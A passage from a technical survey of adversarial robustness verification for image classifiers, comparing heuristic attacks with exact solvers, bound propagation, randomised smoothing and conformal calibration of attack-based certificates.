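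Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 L∞ searches on the ordinarily trained network. In those, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the exact distance averaged 0.038, and the average improvement was about 12%. But in many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% smaller, so the attack's distance was 43% or 67% too large. In these cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. Taking random steps before the descent didn't help much.

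The attack's distances were larger, on average, where Reluplex didn't finish its search. They averaged 0.063 over all 90 searches, so they must have averaged about 0.078 over the 52 unfinished ones, nearly twice the average for the finished ones. Comparisons with exact distances can therefore leave out the inputs that are farthest from the boundary.

Tjeng and colleagues showed what missed examples do to robust accuracy. They settled every image in the MNIST test set for four networks with the same architecture, each trained and tested at a different L∞ radius:

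| Radius | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was nearly right at the smallest radius but almost ten points too high at the largest. PGD usually succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues point out that training could exploit this weakness. A network whose nearest adversarial examples mostly lay just inside ε would appear robust when tested with PGD, even though it was not.

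### Seven attacks against an exact solver

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison to find out whether heuristic attacks could support Counter-Attack, their method for checking inputs as they arrive. They used 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 test images and nine networks per dataset, with between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters each. The nine networks came from three small architectures, each trained in three ways: normally, adversarially with PGD, and adversarially with changes that make the network easier to verify.

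The pool consisted of PGD, BIM, the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, BB and uniform random noise. For each image, Marro and Lombardi kept the smallest L∞ distance that any of the seven found. They gave this distance, increased by at least 5%, to MIPVerify as an upper limit, because a smaller search region speeds up the solver. The main solver run could take two hours per image. Including test runs, the experiment used about 45,000 processor-core hours.

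They tried two groups of settings for the attacks, a "strong" one with thousands of iterations for most attacks and a faster "balanced" one:

| | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over the exact mean distance | 4.09% | 4.65% | 2.21% | 2.04% |
| Images within 1/255 of the exact distance | 79.8% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| R² | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

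R² is the share of the variation in one distance that can be predicted linearly from the other. Marro and Lombardi emphasize R² because a predictable error is easy to correct. An attack that always overestimated the distance by 10% would be as good as an exact one, since the user could divide its estimates by 1.1.

Every figure in the table is an average over nine networks. With the strong settings, the excess on individual networks ranges from 1.51% to 8.76% on MNIST and from 0.26% to 4.42% on CIFAR-10. For all six architectures, it is larger after PGD adversarial training than after ordinary training, so the attacks were less accurate on networks trained to be robust, which are the ones people most want to measure. On the worst network, an adversarially trained one for MNIST, the pool came within 1/255 of the exact distance for only 49% of the images.

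A tolerance of 1/255 is also loose on CIFAR-10. With the strong settings, BB alone returned distances that averaged about six times the exact ones, yet 43% of them were within 1/255 of the exact distance.

Three well-chosen attacks did nearly as well as all seven. On MNIST with the strong settings, the average excess over the true minimum was 10.98% for PGD alone, 4.71% for PGD with Carlini–Wagner and BB, and 4.09% for the whole pool. On CIFAR-10, it was 6.11% for DeepFool alone, 2.54% for DeepFool with PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and 2.21% for the whole pool. Leaving out random noise and the fast gradient sign method didn't change the whole-pool averages. But Marro and Lombardi chose the best combinations by comparing them with the exact distances, which a user with a larger network doesn't have.

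An attack's average error when used alone doesn't reliably show how much it adds to the pool. On MNIST, BB alone overestimated the minimum distance by 18.5% on average, much more than PGD. Yet removing BB raised the pool's average overestimate from 4.09% to 6.76%, a larger increase than from removing any other attack, presumably because BB did well on images where the others failed.

Marro and Lombardi released the adversarial examples from both the solver and the attacks as a dataset, UG100. Anyone with a new attack can run it on the same networks and images and compare its distances with the exact ones. This isn't possible with AttackBench, which scores each attack against the best of the others. UG100 can also help researchers find out why an attack does badly on a particular input.

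### What a 4% error does to a verdict

Suppose that a pool overestimates every distance by exactly 4.09%. At ε = 0.1, it wrongly returns "robust" when d*(x) is at most 0.1 but 1.0409 · d*(x) is above 0.1, which means that d*(x) lies between 0.0961 and 0.1. Three inputs show the effect:

| True distance | Pool's distance | Verdict at ε = 0.1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.052 | not robust | yes |
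| 0.098 | 0.102 | robust | no |
| 0.120 | 0.125 | robust | yes |

How often the pool gives a wrong verdict depends on where the distances lie. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, the pool is wrong for about 2% of inputs. If they all lie between 0.09 and 0.11, it is wrong for about 20%. The same average error can therefore be harmless for one network and serious for another. Training at a fixed radius may well push many distances close to that radius.

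Real errors also vary from input to input. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, an R² of 0.992 is compatible with exact answers for 499 of 500 inputs and a doubled distance for the remaining one. An input with a true distance of 0.06 might then be assigned 0.12, making the verdict at ε = 0.1 wrong even though the true distance is well below the threshold. Dividing by 1.0409 would not correct this. One such input in 500 hardly affects an estimate of average robustness, but the error matters a lot for a decision about that particular input. Turning measured errors into a guarantee requires further assumptions.

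### Does the result carry over to other networks?

The networks were small so that the solver could finish, and they were not very accurate, scoring 84% to 96% on MNIST and 32% to 56% on CIFAR-10. Marro and Lombardi warn that the results might not hold for other data or other defended models. The experiment covers only the L∞ norm.

Marro and Lombardi's results also leave out images for which MIPVerify had not proved its answer optimal, on average 11.95% for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR-10, and 44% for one CIFAR-10 network. If these images resemble the ones that Reluplex could not finish, they lie farther from the boundary, where PGD tends to do worse. If the attack pool overestimated the minimum distance by 20% on the missing CIFAR-10 images, the average overestimate would rise from 2.2% to about 5%.

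On three of the CIFAR-10 networks, the solver proved every answer optimal, and the pool's excess was between 2.1% and 3.1%, similar to its excess on the other networks. This is some evidence against a large effect, but these three networks were also the smallest in the experiment, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Gradient masking is a more serious concern, because none of the 18 networks was built to mask its gradients. The quantised classifier from the example of useless gradients has a boundary distance of 0.25, but PGD finds no adversarial example for it, so its distance under PGD is infinite. A pool's accuracy on ordinary networks therefore can't show how accurate it will be on a network with an unusual defence.

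On larger networks, we usually know only that the true distance lies between an attack's answer and a lower bound from an incomplete verifier, which proves robustness for some inputs and leaves others undecided. Tjeng and colleagues found that, for small MNIST networks with ordinary training, the best certified L∞ lower bound was less than half the exact distance. If an attack returns 0.104 and the lower bound is 0.05, the attack's answer could be anywhere from exact to more than double the true distance. The experiment gives good reason to trust a varied pool of attacks on small networks with useful gradients. Trusting one on large image classifiers is a guess, because exact solvers can't yet check the results there.

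### What exact verification reaches in 2025 and 2026

The number of units alone is a poor predictor of whether a solver can handle a network. By 2019, MIPVerify had determined whether a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units was robust at a radius of 8/255 for all but 0.31% of the test images. Training had made that network easy to verify, so only about 1,900 units per image remained undecided. It also classified only 27% of the test images correctly.

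Networks with ordinary training are much harder to certify. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the yearly VNN-COMP competition from 2021 to 2025, on ten four-layer networks with at least 99.4% accuracy on MNIST. With five minutes per image, the verifier proved robustness for 82% of the images on average at an L∞ radius of 0.006, but only 22% at 0.008. Both radii are less than a tenth of the 0.1 often used for MNIST. Some of the images without a proof may not be robust, so the verifier's limits may not explain the whole drop.

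*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) speeds up verification by grouping images that the network processes in similar ways and verifying each group together from an intermediate layer onward. If the joint proof fails, the system, BaVerLy, separates out a suspect image and continues with the others. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking images one by one, and in the best case it reduced the time from 24 hours to 6. Verification time still grows exponentially with the number of undecided units.

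L0 robustness is hard to verify for a different reason: the verifier has to consider which pixels change, and a 28-by-28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) covers many such sets with one proof and splits a group only when its proof fails. With five changed pixels, its verifier settled 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, while the strongest earlier method settled 42.5%. On convolutional networks, the two methods settled 85.9% and 61.4%. The images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, so these results also cover only small images.

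### How an "exact" answer can be wrong

An exact solver is given a problem in real numbers, but the solver and the network both round their calculations. In the encoding of a ReLU unit, the constraint v ≤ u·a keeps the output v at zero when a is 0. Solvers typically accept a value such as 0.00001 as zero. If u is 3, this tolerance makes no practical difference, but if u is 10,000, a unit that should be off can output 0.1, and the error passes to later layers. Deng and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on the solver being sound.

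Even a solver without rounding errors may verify a different function from the one the network computes when it runs, because the network's own arithmetic rounds. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, so it evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format. A network adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size.

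Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack on verifiers. They modified an MNIST network by adding units that compute sums like these and change the prediction when the result matches a particular precision or order of addition. One such network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had 0.11% accuracy on images processed one at a time and 98.11% on batches of ten, with the same graphics processor and software in both cases.

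Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, in ten configurations. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the backdoors that depend on the order of operations. That last backdoor didn't activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried, but a verifier that covers all possible orders should still detect it. They suggest that verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the system that runs the network. If that system always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier that follows the same order and rounding rules can give a valid guarantee.

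These networks were sabotaged, so the results don't show how often rounding accidentally invalidates a certificate. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites a benchmark by Manino and colleagues that targets floating-point errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. The paper also reports that in VNN-COMP 2025 the same verification could give different results on different hardware.

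Heuristic attacks can help catch such errors. If an attack finds an adversarial example closer than the solver's supposed minimum, and the deployed network assigns it a different class, the solver's answer is wrong for that network. In Marro and Lombardi's plots, no attack distance falls below the exact one. Their solver's bounds also had to agree to within about 0.00001, so rounding is unlikely to explain why attack distances exceed the exact ones by 4% on average. Small errors matter more for a certificate, because a single misclassified input inside the ball makes it false.

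## What does a certificate relative to an attack assert?

A robustness result for an input x can take either of two forms:

1. No adversarial example exists within ε of x.
2. Attack A, with stated settings and a stated budget, found no adversarial example within ε of x.

An oracle-relative certificate records a search and covers only the inputs that the attack tried, whereas a formal robustness certificate covers every input in the ball.

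The first implies the second, assuming that the oracle checks the class and distance of every candidate, because an attack can't find an adversarial example that doesn't exist. The second doesn't imply the first. In the example with the half-plane and the disc, the attack found nothing within 0.5 of the origin, although the disc was only 0.35 away.

An added premise about the attack can close this gap. If A is exact, it would have found any adversarial example within ε, so its failure proves robustness. A weaker premise is that A overestimates the boundary distance by at most a known factor on inputs like x:

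d_A(x) ≤ (1 + c) · d*(x)

If A finds nothing within ε, then d_A(x) is larger than ε, so d*(x) is larger than ε / (1 + c). With c = 10%, a failed search within 0.10 shows robustness only up to about 0.091, so showing that the classifier is robust at 0.10 takes a failed search within 0.11.

The premise has to hold for x itself, so an average such as Marro and Lombardi's 4% isn't enough. Checking it directly would require knowing d*(x), which would make the attack unnecessary.

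### Soundness and completeness

Szász and colleagues use two terms from formal verification. They call a verifier sound if it returns "robust" only when the classifier is robust, and complete if it returns "robust" whenever the classifier is robust. A verifier may also return "unknown".

| Procedure | If it returns "robust" | If it doesn't | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic attack | nothing follows | an adversarial example proves non-robustness | no | yes |
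| Lower-bound method | a proof of robustness | nothing follows | yes | no |
| Exact attack | a proof of robustness | an adversarial example proves non-robustness | yes | yes |

Szász and colleagues point out that a heuristic attack is complete if its failures are read as "robust", because it never finds an adversarial example for a robust input. Completeness alone is of little use, since a program that returned "robust" for every input would also be complete. Soundness alone is just as easy to achieve, by always returning "unknown". Calling an attack complete can mislead because many authors use "complete verifier" for a tool that is also sound.

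The attack is complete only if the search runs on the deployed network. If it runs on a copy with different rounding, it may find an adversarial example that the deployed network classifies correctly.

The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" depend on which result a paper counts as positive. Marro and Lombardi write that heuristic attacks can't produce false positives, because they count an input as positive when it is flagged as non-robust. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) count an input as positive when it is verified as robust, so sound verifiers can't produce false positives.

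### The interval between proof and attack

A lower-bound method proves that no adversarial example lies within some distance of x, and an attack finds one at some larger distance. The boundary distance lies between the two:

proved lower bound ≤ d*(x) ≤ d_A(x)

Suppose that the lower bound is 0.04 and the attack distance is 0.07. Three radii then lead to three different conclusions:

| ε | Position | Conclusion | Reason |
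|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | below the interval | robust | the proof covers the whole ball |
| 0.05 | inside the interval | undecided | the proof doesn't reach this far, and the attack found nothing this close |
| 0.08 | above the interval | not robust | the ball contains the adversarial example at 0.07 |

At ε = 0.05, the attack alone would have returned "robust" and the lower-bound method alone "unknown", and only the second answer is justified. More computation can narrow the interval from either side. A user who runs several methods keeps the smallest attack distance and the largest proved bound.

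*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines the task of finding a robustness radius this way. Its procedure bisects ε with the verifier Marabou until the interval is at most 0.001 wide. To save time, the verifier stores combinations of active and inactive ReLU units that it has ruled out. Combinations ruled out for one ball are also ruled out for any smaller ball around the same point. Reusing them cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds per image. Even so, the procedure reached the required precision for only 185 of 1,000 MNIST images on a fully connected network, compared with 160 without the stored combinations.

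Over a whole test set, the share of inputs that a sound verifier certifies is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the share that survives an attack is an upper bound. In one of Maleki and Adibi's MNIST experiments, the upper bound was 48%. A fast verifier based on linear programming certified 14% of the inputs, and a slower one based on semidefinite programming, a more general kind of convex optimisation, certified 22%. Running the fast one first and the slow one on the remaining inputs certified 36% and took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the slow one alone. True robust accuracy was therefore between 36% and 48%. The slow verifier has tighter bounds in theory, but it often failed to converge, so it missed inputs that the fast one could certify.

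Certified accuracy thus depends on the verifier, much as robust accuracy under attack depends on the attack. Maleki and Adibi add that a network trained to suit one verifier can score poorly under another. A weak verifier underestimates a network's robustness, whereas a weak attack overestimates it.

Attacks can also show where a proof is worth attempting. At a fixed radius, the smallest lead that PGD finds for the predicted class is an upper bound on the true smallest lead. If it is negative, the network isn't robust at that radius, so no verifier can prove that it is. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses PGD's upper bounds to judge lower bounds for L2 changes. Its method adds ideas from semidefinite programming to bound propagation, and its bounds came closer to PGD's values than those of the older method α-CROWN. On a large CIFAR-10 network, α-CROWN's bound dropped rapidly as the radius grew.

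### Bound propagation

Bound propagation, the basis of many lower-bound methods, computes limits on each network layer's outputs over all inputs in the ball. If these limits imply that the predicted class always scores higher than every other class, the network is robust at that radius.

Take a network with a single input p, starting at 0, and two ReLU units:

v₁ = max(2 + 2p, 0), v₂ = max(1 + p, 0), lead = 1.5 + v₂ − v₁

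For p above −1, both units are active and the lead equals 0.5 − p, so the class changes at p = 0.5. When p ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, interval arithmetic gives v₁ ≤ 2.6 and v₂ ≥ 0.7, so the lead is at least 1.5 + 0.7 − 2.6 = −0.4. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove that the network is robust at 0.3, although it is. The calculation combines the highest v₁ with the lowest v₂, which would require p to be 0.3 and −0.3 at once. Interval arithmetic can certify this network only up to about 0.17.

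Methods such as CROWN keep a linear formula in p for each unit instead of two numbers. The formulas track how v₁ and v₂ vary together, so they give the lead as 0.5 − p, which is at least 0.2. In this example, these methods certify every radius below the true radius of 0.5.

The formulas are exact here because both units stay active. For a unit whose input t may have either sign, with l < 0 < u as its limits, Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the pair of lines that replaces the exact output v:

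α·t ≤ v ≤ u(t − l) / (u − l)

Any α from 0 to 1 is valid, so the method can choose the value that gives the tightest result. The lines enclose every output the unit can produce, along with some it can't. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), attributes soundness to this containment. The last step minimises a linear function over the ball, and this minimum has a simple formula for the usual norms. For L0, Deng and colleagues keep the same procedure and change only the set over which it takes minima and maxima.

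A cruder certificate uses the formula behind CLEVER but replaces the estimated limit on the gradient with a proved one. In the example, v₁ can change at a rate of up to 2 and v₂ at a rate of up to 1, so the lead can fall at a rate of at most 3. The proof covers radii below 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17, the same as interval arithmetic.

All these guarantees concern the network itself, and they hold with certainty when it is computed in exact real arithmetic. They don't rule out the rounding problems that Szász and colleagues exploited.

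### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier from the one it starts with. Given a classifier f, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x many times, classifies each noisy copy with f and returns the most common class. This procedure defines a new classifier g. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class and p₂ an upper bound on the probability of any other. If p₁ is larger, the class that g assigns can't change within an L2 distance of

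R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The formula works because the noise clouds around two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so a large majority at one of them can't disappear at the other.

The two probabilities have to be estimated from samples, so each certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same class, at 99.9% confidence p₁ is about 0.993 and R is about 2.5σ. A larger radius requires more noise or more copies, however stable the classifier is.

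The half-plane and the disc show why the certificate doesn't apply to f. With σ = 0.25, about 0.6% of the noisy copies of the origin land in class B, nearly all of them in the disc. These exact probabilities give R = 0.63. This radius is correct for g, because the disc is too small to contain most of the noisy copies of any point. But f still assigns (0, 0.35) to class B, so anyone who certifies g and then deploys f to save computation has no guarantee.

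According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), smoothing works with almost any network but needs many evaluations per input, while bound propagation restricts the choice of network, usually requires special training and becomes computationally demanding as networks grow.

### Who may call it a certificate?

Most authors reserve the word "certificate" for proofs. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies classifiers that round pixel values before processing an image, and defines a local certificate as a condition that implies robustness at an input. Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, and ε is 0.3 in L∞. If every pixel of an image is below 0.2 or above 0.8, no allowed change moves any pixel across the threshold. The network therefore always receives the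 same rounded image, which proves robustness. A gradient attack may fail against this classifier whether or not the condition holds, because rounding removes the gradient, so Chen and colleagues treat accuracy under attack only as an estimate.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) gives a practical reason to require proofs, namely that they end the cycle in which a new attack breaks each new defence. A certificate that the next attack can invalidate doesn't end that cycle.

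Marro and Lombardi use "certificate" more broadly, although they put the word in quotation marks when the attack is heuristic. They argue that attacking a classifier and certifying it are complementary tasks, so an attack strong enough to be almost exact is a useful certification tool where proofs take too much computation. In their experiment, the faster of the two groups of attack settings took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the run with the exact solver took 45,000 processor-core hours.

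This is a good argument for using attacks but a weaker one for using the word, since people who summarise the result can easily drop the quotation marks. A phrase such as "no adversarial example found by APGD" states the condition explicitly.

Cullen and colleagues think the word "certified" is too strong even for proofs, because it suggests that the system is secure. A sound certificate doesn't show that the label is right or that the input is genuine. In the plane example, an attacker who moves the input from the origin to (1.3, 0) puts it in class B, 0.3 from the border, and a verifier can then correctly certify the altered input at a radius of 0.2. Attackers can even use published certificates to rule out regions they would otherwise search.

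### Writing the attack into the definition

*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) makes the dependence on an attack explicit by listing the arguments of several robustness measures. Adversarial robustness depends on the input, its label, the norm, ε and the classifier. Attack failure rate and adversarial accuracy also depend on the attack, f_attack, which returns a set of candidate inputs. The attack fails if no candidate within ε is misclassified. Adversarial accuracy also requires the classifier to classify the original input correctly.

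Because the attack is an argument, a different attack gives a different quantity, as it does for surrogate risk and for the error relative to an attacker in learning theory. Mu and Lim note that a ranking of models by adversarial accuracy may differ from a ranking by adversarial robustness, especially after adversarial training. (One sentence in their text reverses the logic and infers non-robustness from a failed search, but their table has it the right way round.)

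### What the statement has to name

A reader can use an oracle-relative certificate only if it contains enough detail to repeat the search and judge its strength:

| Item | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | weights file, preprocessing, 32-bit arithmetic | another training run gives a different network |
| Norm and ε | L∞, 8/255 | the allowed changes are unknown |
| Attack pool | APGD with the DLR loss, and FMN | different attacks miss different adversarial examples |
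| Code version | library and release number | two versions of an attack can differ in strength |
| Budget | 1,000 passes per attack, five starts | the search may have been too short |
| Random seeds | 0 to 4 | nobody can repeat the same search |
| Inputs | test images 1 to 1,000 | the selection may have been favourable |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | readers can't tell which attacks existed |

Much of this agrees with the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who ask for a precise threat model, every attack setting, the accuracy without an attack, and the release of code and trained models. The code version deserves its own row because Cinà and colleagues found large gaps between libraries' versions of the same attack. The budget matters in comparisons too, since they also found that researchers introducing new attacks had tested them against older ones with different settings and numbers of passes.

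Random seeds can affect the attack's starting points, the output of a randomised classifier, and the initial weights in training. For randomised classifiers, Croce and Hein classified the same adversarial examples five times and reported the mean and standard deviation. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* shows that networks that differ only in their training seed can differ greatly in certified robustness. A result for one set of weights therefore doesn't necessarily hold for other networks with the same architecture.

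Athalye and colleagues recommend a shorter statement for defences. Their example claim gives an accuracy, a norm, a radius of 0.031 and the attacker's access to the network. It deliberately does not specify an attack, because it is meant to hold against every attack within those limits, and anyone can try to refute it. The oracle-relative certificate is the evidence for such a claim.

A later attack can disprove a claim of robustness that rests on an earlier attack's failure. Suppose that attack A finds no adversarial example within 8/255 of an image, and a year later attack B finds one at 5/255. It is still true that A found nothing, but the classifier was never robust at 8/255. If an attack instead finds an adversarial example within a radius certified by a sound method, there must be a mistake in the proof or the software, or the deployed network must differ from the verified one.

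### Robust at the tested points

Certificates of either kind usually cover one input at a time, and a test set contains only finitely many inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva (2025) argue in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that this does not settle whether the classifier as a whole is robust.

Their example is a classifier with one real-valued feature and five training points. The points 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. A standard program learns a threshold at about 0.6946, which classifies all five correctly. The nearest training point, 0.7, is about 0.0054 away, so the classifier is robust at every training point for ε = 0.005. But it isn't robust at the threshold for any positive ε, because it assigns inputs just below the threshold to the other class.

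The same thing happens to any classifier that uses at least two classes on real-valued features. The predicted class has to change somewhere, and a point on the boundary between classes has differently classified inputs arbitrarily close to it. If the features vary in fixed steps, the result holds once ε is at least one step.

Izza and Marques-Silva also searched for such points in five image networks. They gave Marabou two copies of each network and had it search for any two inputs within ε of each other that receive different classes. For three networks, it found a pair in less than a minute, even at an L∞ distance of 0.001. For the other two, both convolutional, it reached the one-hour limit without an answer.

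From this they conclude that nobody can certify the robustness of a non-constant classifier, and that VNN-COMP results declaring networks robust are "necessarily incorrect". In a longer version from 2023, Izza and Marques-Silva called certification efforts "necessarily futile". These claims are too strong for local robustness, because a proof that the example classifier is robust at 0.7 for ε = 0.005 remains valid whatever the classifier does at 0.6946.

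The criticised definition, which asks for a guarantee around "any input" that the prediction is constant within "some set", can be read in two ways. With one fixed radius for all inputs, only a constant classifier can satisfy it. If the radius may shrink near the border, a guarantee is possible everywhere except on the border.

Their argument does show that a percentage measured on a test set describes that test set. If future inputs come from the same distribution, the percentage should hold approximately for them too. In the example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the classifier is non-robust at ε = 0.005 for about 1% of them, although it is robust at all five training points. Izza and Marques-Silva reply that a distribution inferred from a tiny part of the input space may be wrong, and that an unlikely input can still occur.

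Cullen and colleagues describe a type of classifier that avoids the problem by abstaining near the border. The example classifier could refuse to classify inputs within 0.005 of its threshold. Any two inputs less than 0.01 apart would then receive the same class, unless the classifier abstained on at least one of them.

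## Can an attack-based oracle be given a statistical guarantee?

A failed attack proves robustness at x only if the attack overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example by at most a known factor, and checking this requires the true distance, d*(x). Calibration assumes only that the factor holds for most inputs of the same kind as x. The user runs both the attack and an exact solver on a sample of inputs, then uses the attack's errors there to bound its errors on future inputs without running the solver on them.

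Marro and Lombardi calibrated their attack pool this way. For each network, they used quantile regression to fit a straight line that predicts the exact distance from the attack distance, placed so that a chosen share of the exact distances falls below it. A line with 1% of them below it gives a cautious estimate, since the exact distance should be smaller for only one input in a hundred. They tested the lines on images held out from the fit. On the nine MNIST networks, an average of between 0.97% and 1.30% of the exact distances fell below the 1% line. The 99% line, which reduces false alarms but misses more adversarial examples, was less accurate. On one network, only about 90% of the exact distances fell below it.

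These tests are encouraging, but quantile regression doesn't guarantee the chosen share for a finite sample. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses only the ranks of the errors, provides that guarantee.

### A conformal limit on the distance

The following construction is an illustration, not a published method:

1. Draw 99 inputs at random from the same source as the future inputs.
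2. For each one, compute d*(x) with an exact solver and d_A(x) with the attack.
3. Compute the ratio d*(x) / d_A(x), which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when the attack is exact.
4. Sort the ratios and let q be the fifth smallest.

Then, for a new input x,

d*(x) ≥ q · d_A(x) with probability at least 95%

The proof requires only that the 100 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new input's ratio is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the ratios are sorted. It is smaller than q only if it is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5/100. Ties can only lower this probability.

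If q is 0.90 and the attack returns a distance of 0.10, the lower limit on d*(x) is 0.09. The oracle would return "robust" at ε = 0.10 only if the attack distance were above 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.111.

With n calibration inputs and an allowed error rate α, q is the ratio in position α(n + 1), rounded down. An error rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 inputs, and 1% requires at least 99.

The proof does not assume that the attack is effective. If the network masks its gradients, the attack might find nothing for ten of the 99 inputs, although adversarial examples exist. Their attack distances are then infinite, so their ratios count as zero. This makes q zero too, and the lower limit is still valid but useless. Calibration can therefore reveal masking that an attack's good results on other networks would not. The user has to repeat the calibration for every network and every change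 to the attack's settings, and the solver must be able to handle the network.

### What the 95% covers

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs, whereas a solver's proof is pointwise and holds for the particular input.

A marginal guarantee can hold even when the lower limit is wrong for every input in a group. Suppose that 4% of inputs resemble the origin in the half-plane and disc example, where the attack returns 1.00 and the true distance is 0.35. If q is 0.90, the lower limit for all these inputs is 0.90, far above the true distance. The 95% guarantee can still hold, because the errors affect only 4% of inputs.

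The guarantee also doesn't mean that 95% of "robust" verdicts are correct. Out of 1,000 inputs, about 50 may have a lower limit that is too high. If the oracle gives only 100 "robust" verdicts, all 50 of these inputs could be among them, and half of those verdicts would be wrong.

The average is also taken over the choice of the 99 calibration inputs. If a sample happens to contain few inputs on which the attack does badly, q is too large. Across samples, the error rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and it exceeds 10% for about one sample in 40. With 999 inputs and the 50th smallest ratio, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

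### When the solver runs out of time

Exact solvers don't finish on every input. Marro and Lombardi, for example, left out an average of 16.3% of their CIFAR-10 images. If we calibrate only on the remaining images, they are not exchangeable with a new one, because the solver might fail on the new image. The 95% guarantee then applies only to inputs the solver can finish. If the solver would fail on 16.3% of future inputs and the limit is wrong for all of them, the overall guarantee drops to 0.837 × 95%, or about 80%.

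Proved lower bounds repair this. A branch-and-bound solver that stops early still returns a distance within which it has ruled out adversarial examples. Let l(x) be this bound, or d*(x) itself if the solver finishes. The user keeps all 99 inputs and takes the fifth smallest value of l(x) / d_A(x) as q. The proof then has two steps:

- The bound that the solver would return for the new input, under the same time limit, is at least q · d_A(x) with probability at least 95%.
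- The true distance d*(x) is never below that bound.

The user doesn't have to run the solver on the new input, because the argument only uses the result the solver would have given. But the time limit has to follow the same rule for every input, so the user can't give extra time to the inputs with the worst ratios.

The repaired limit can be much lower. If the solver fails to finish on 16 of the 99 inputs and its bounds on those inputs are half the attack distance, q is at most 0.5. An attack distance of 0.10 then gives a lower limit of at most 0.05, instead of 0.09.

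*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) similarly calibrates against lower bounds, in order to speed up randomised smoothing. It trains a second network to predict, in one forward pass, the probability p₁ of the most common class, which smoothing normally estimates from thousands of noisy copies. The exact p₁ is unknown even for the calibration inputs, so the method compares each prediction with a lower bound computed from samples. It chooses a correction δ at least as large as nearly all the differences and subtracts it from every later prediction. If the network predicts 0.95, δ is 0.05 and the noise level σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 instead of 0.82. Because the sampled bounds can also be wrong, the total error rate is the sum of an allowance for the sampling and one for the conformal step.

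In image experiments, the share of inputs that the method both certified and classified correctly was within 0.84 percentage points of the share for ordinary smoothing. After about 100,000 inputs, the method had saved as much computation as it took to prepare the second network.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Exchangeability also fails if someone alters the new input. Suppose the lower limit is too high for only 1% of ordinary inputs, but nearly every input is close to a point where the limit is too high. An attacker who moves each input to such a point can raise the error rate from 1% to nearly 100%.

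Work on conformal prediction addresses a related problem. Conformal prediction usually outputs a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, but an altered input can break this guarantee. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) describes the basic remedy of replacing each score with a proved bound on how far an attacker could push it within ε. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) obtains such bounds from a neural network verifier. One variant runs the verifier on every new input, while the other runs it only on the calibration inputs and sets a more cautious threshold.

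For attack distances, the same remedy would require a proven lower bound on the ratio d*/d_A that holds throughout the ball. Computing such a bound is likely to be at least as hard as certifying the classifier, which calibration was meant to avoid.

### ProxC: a cheap substitute for smoothing

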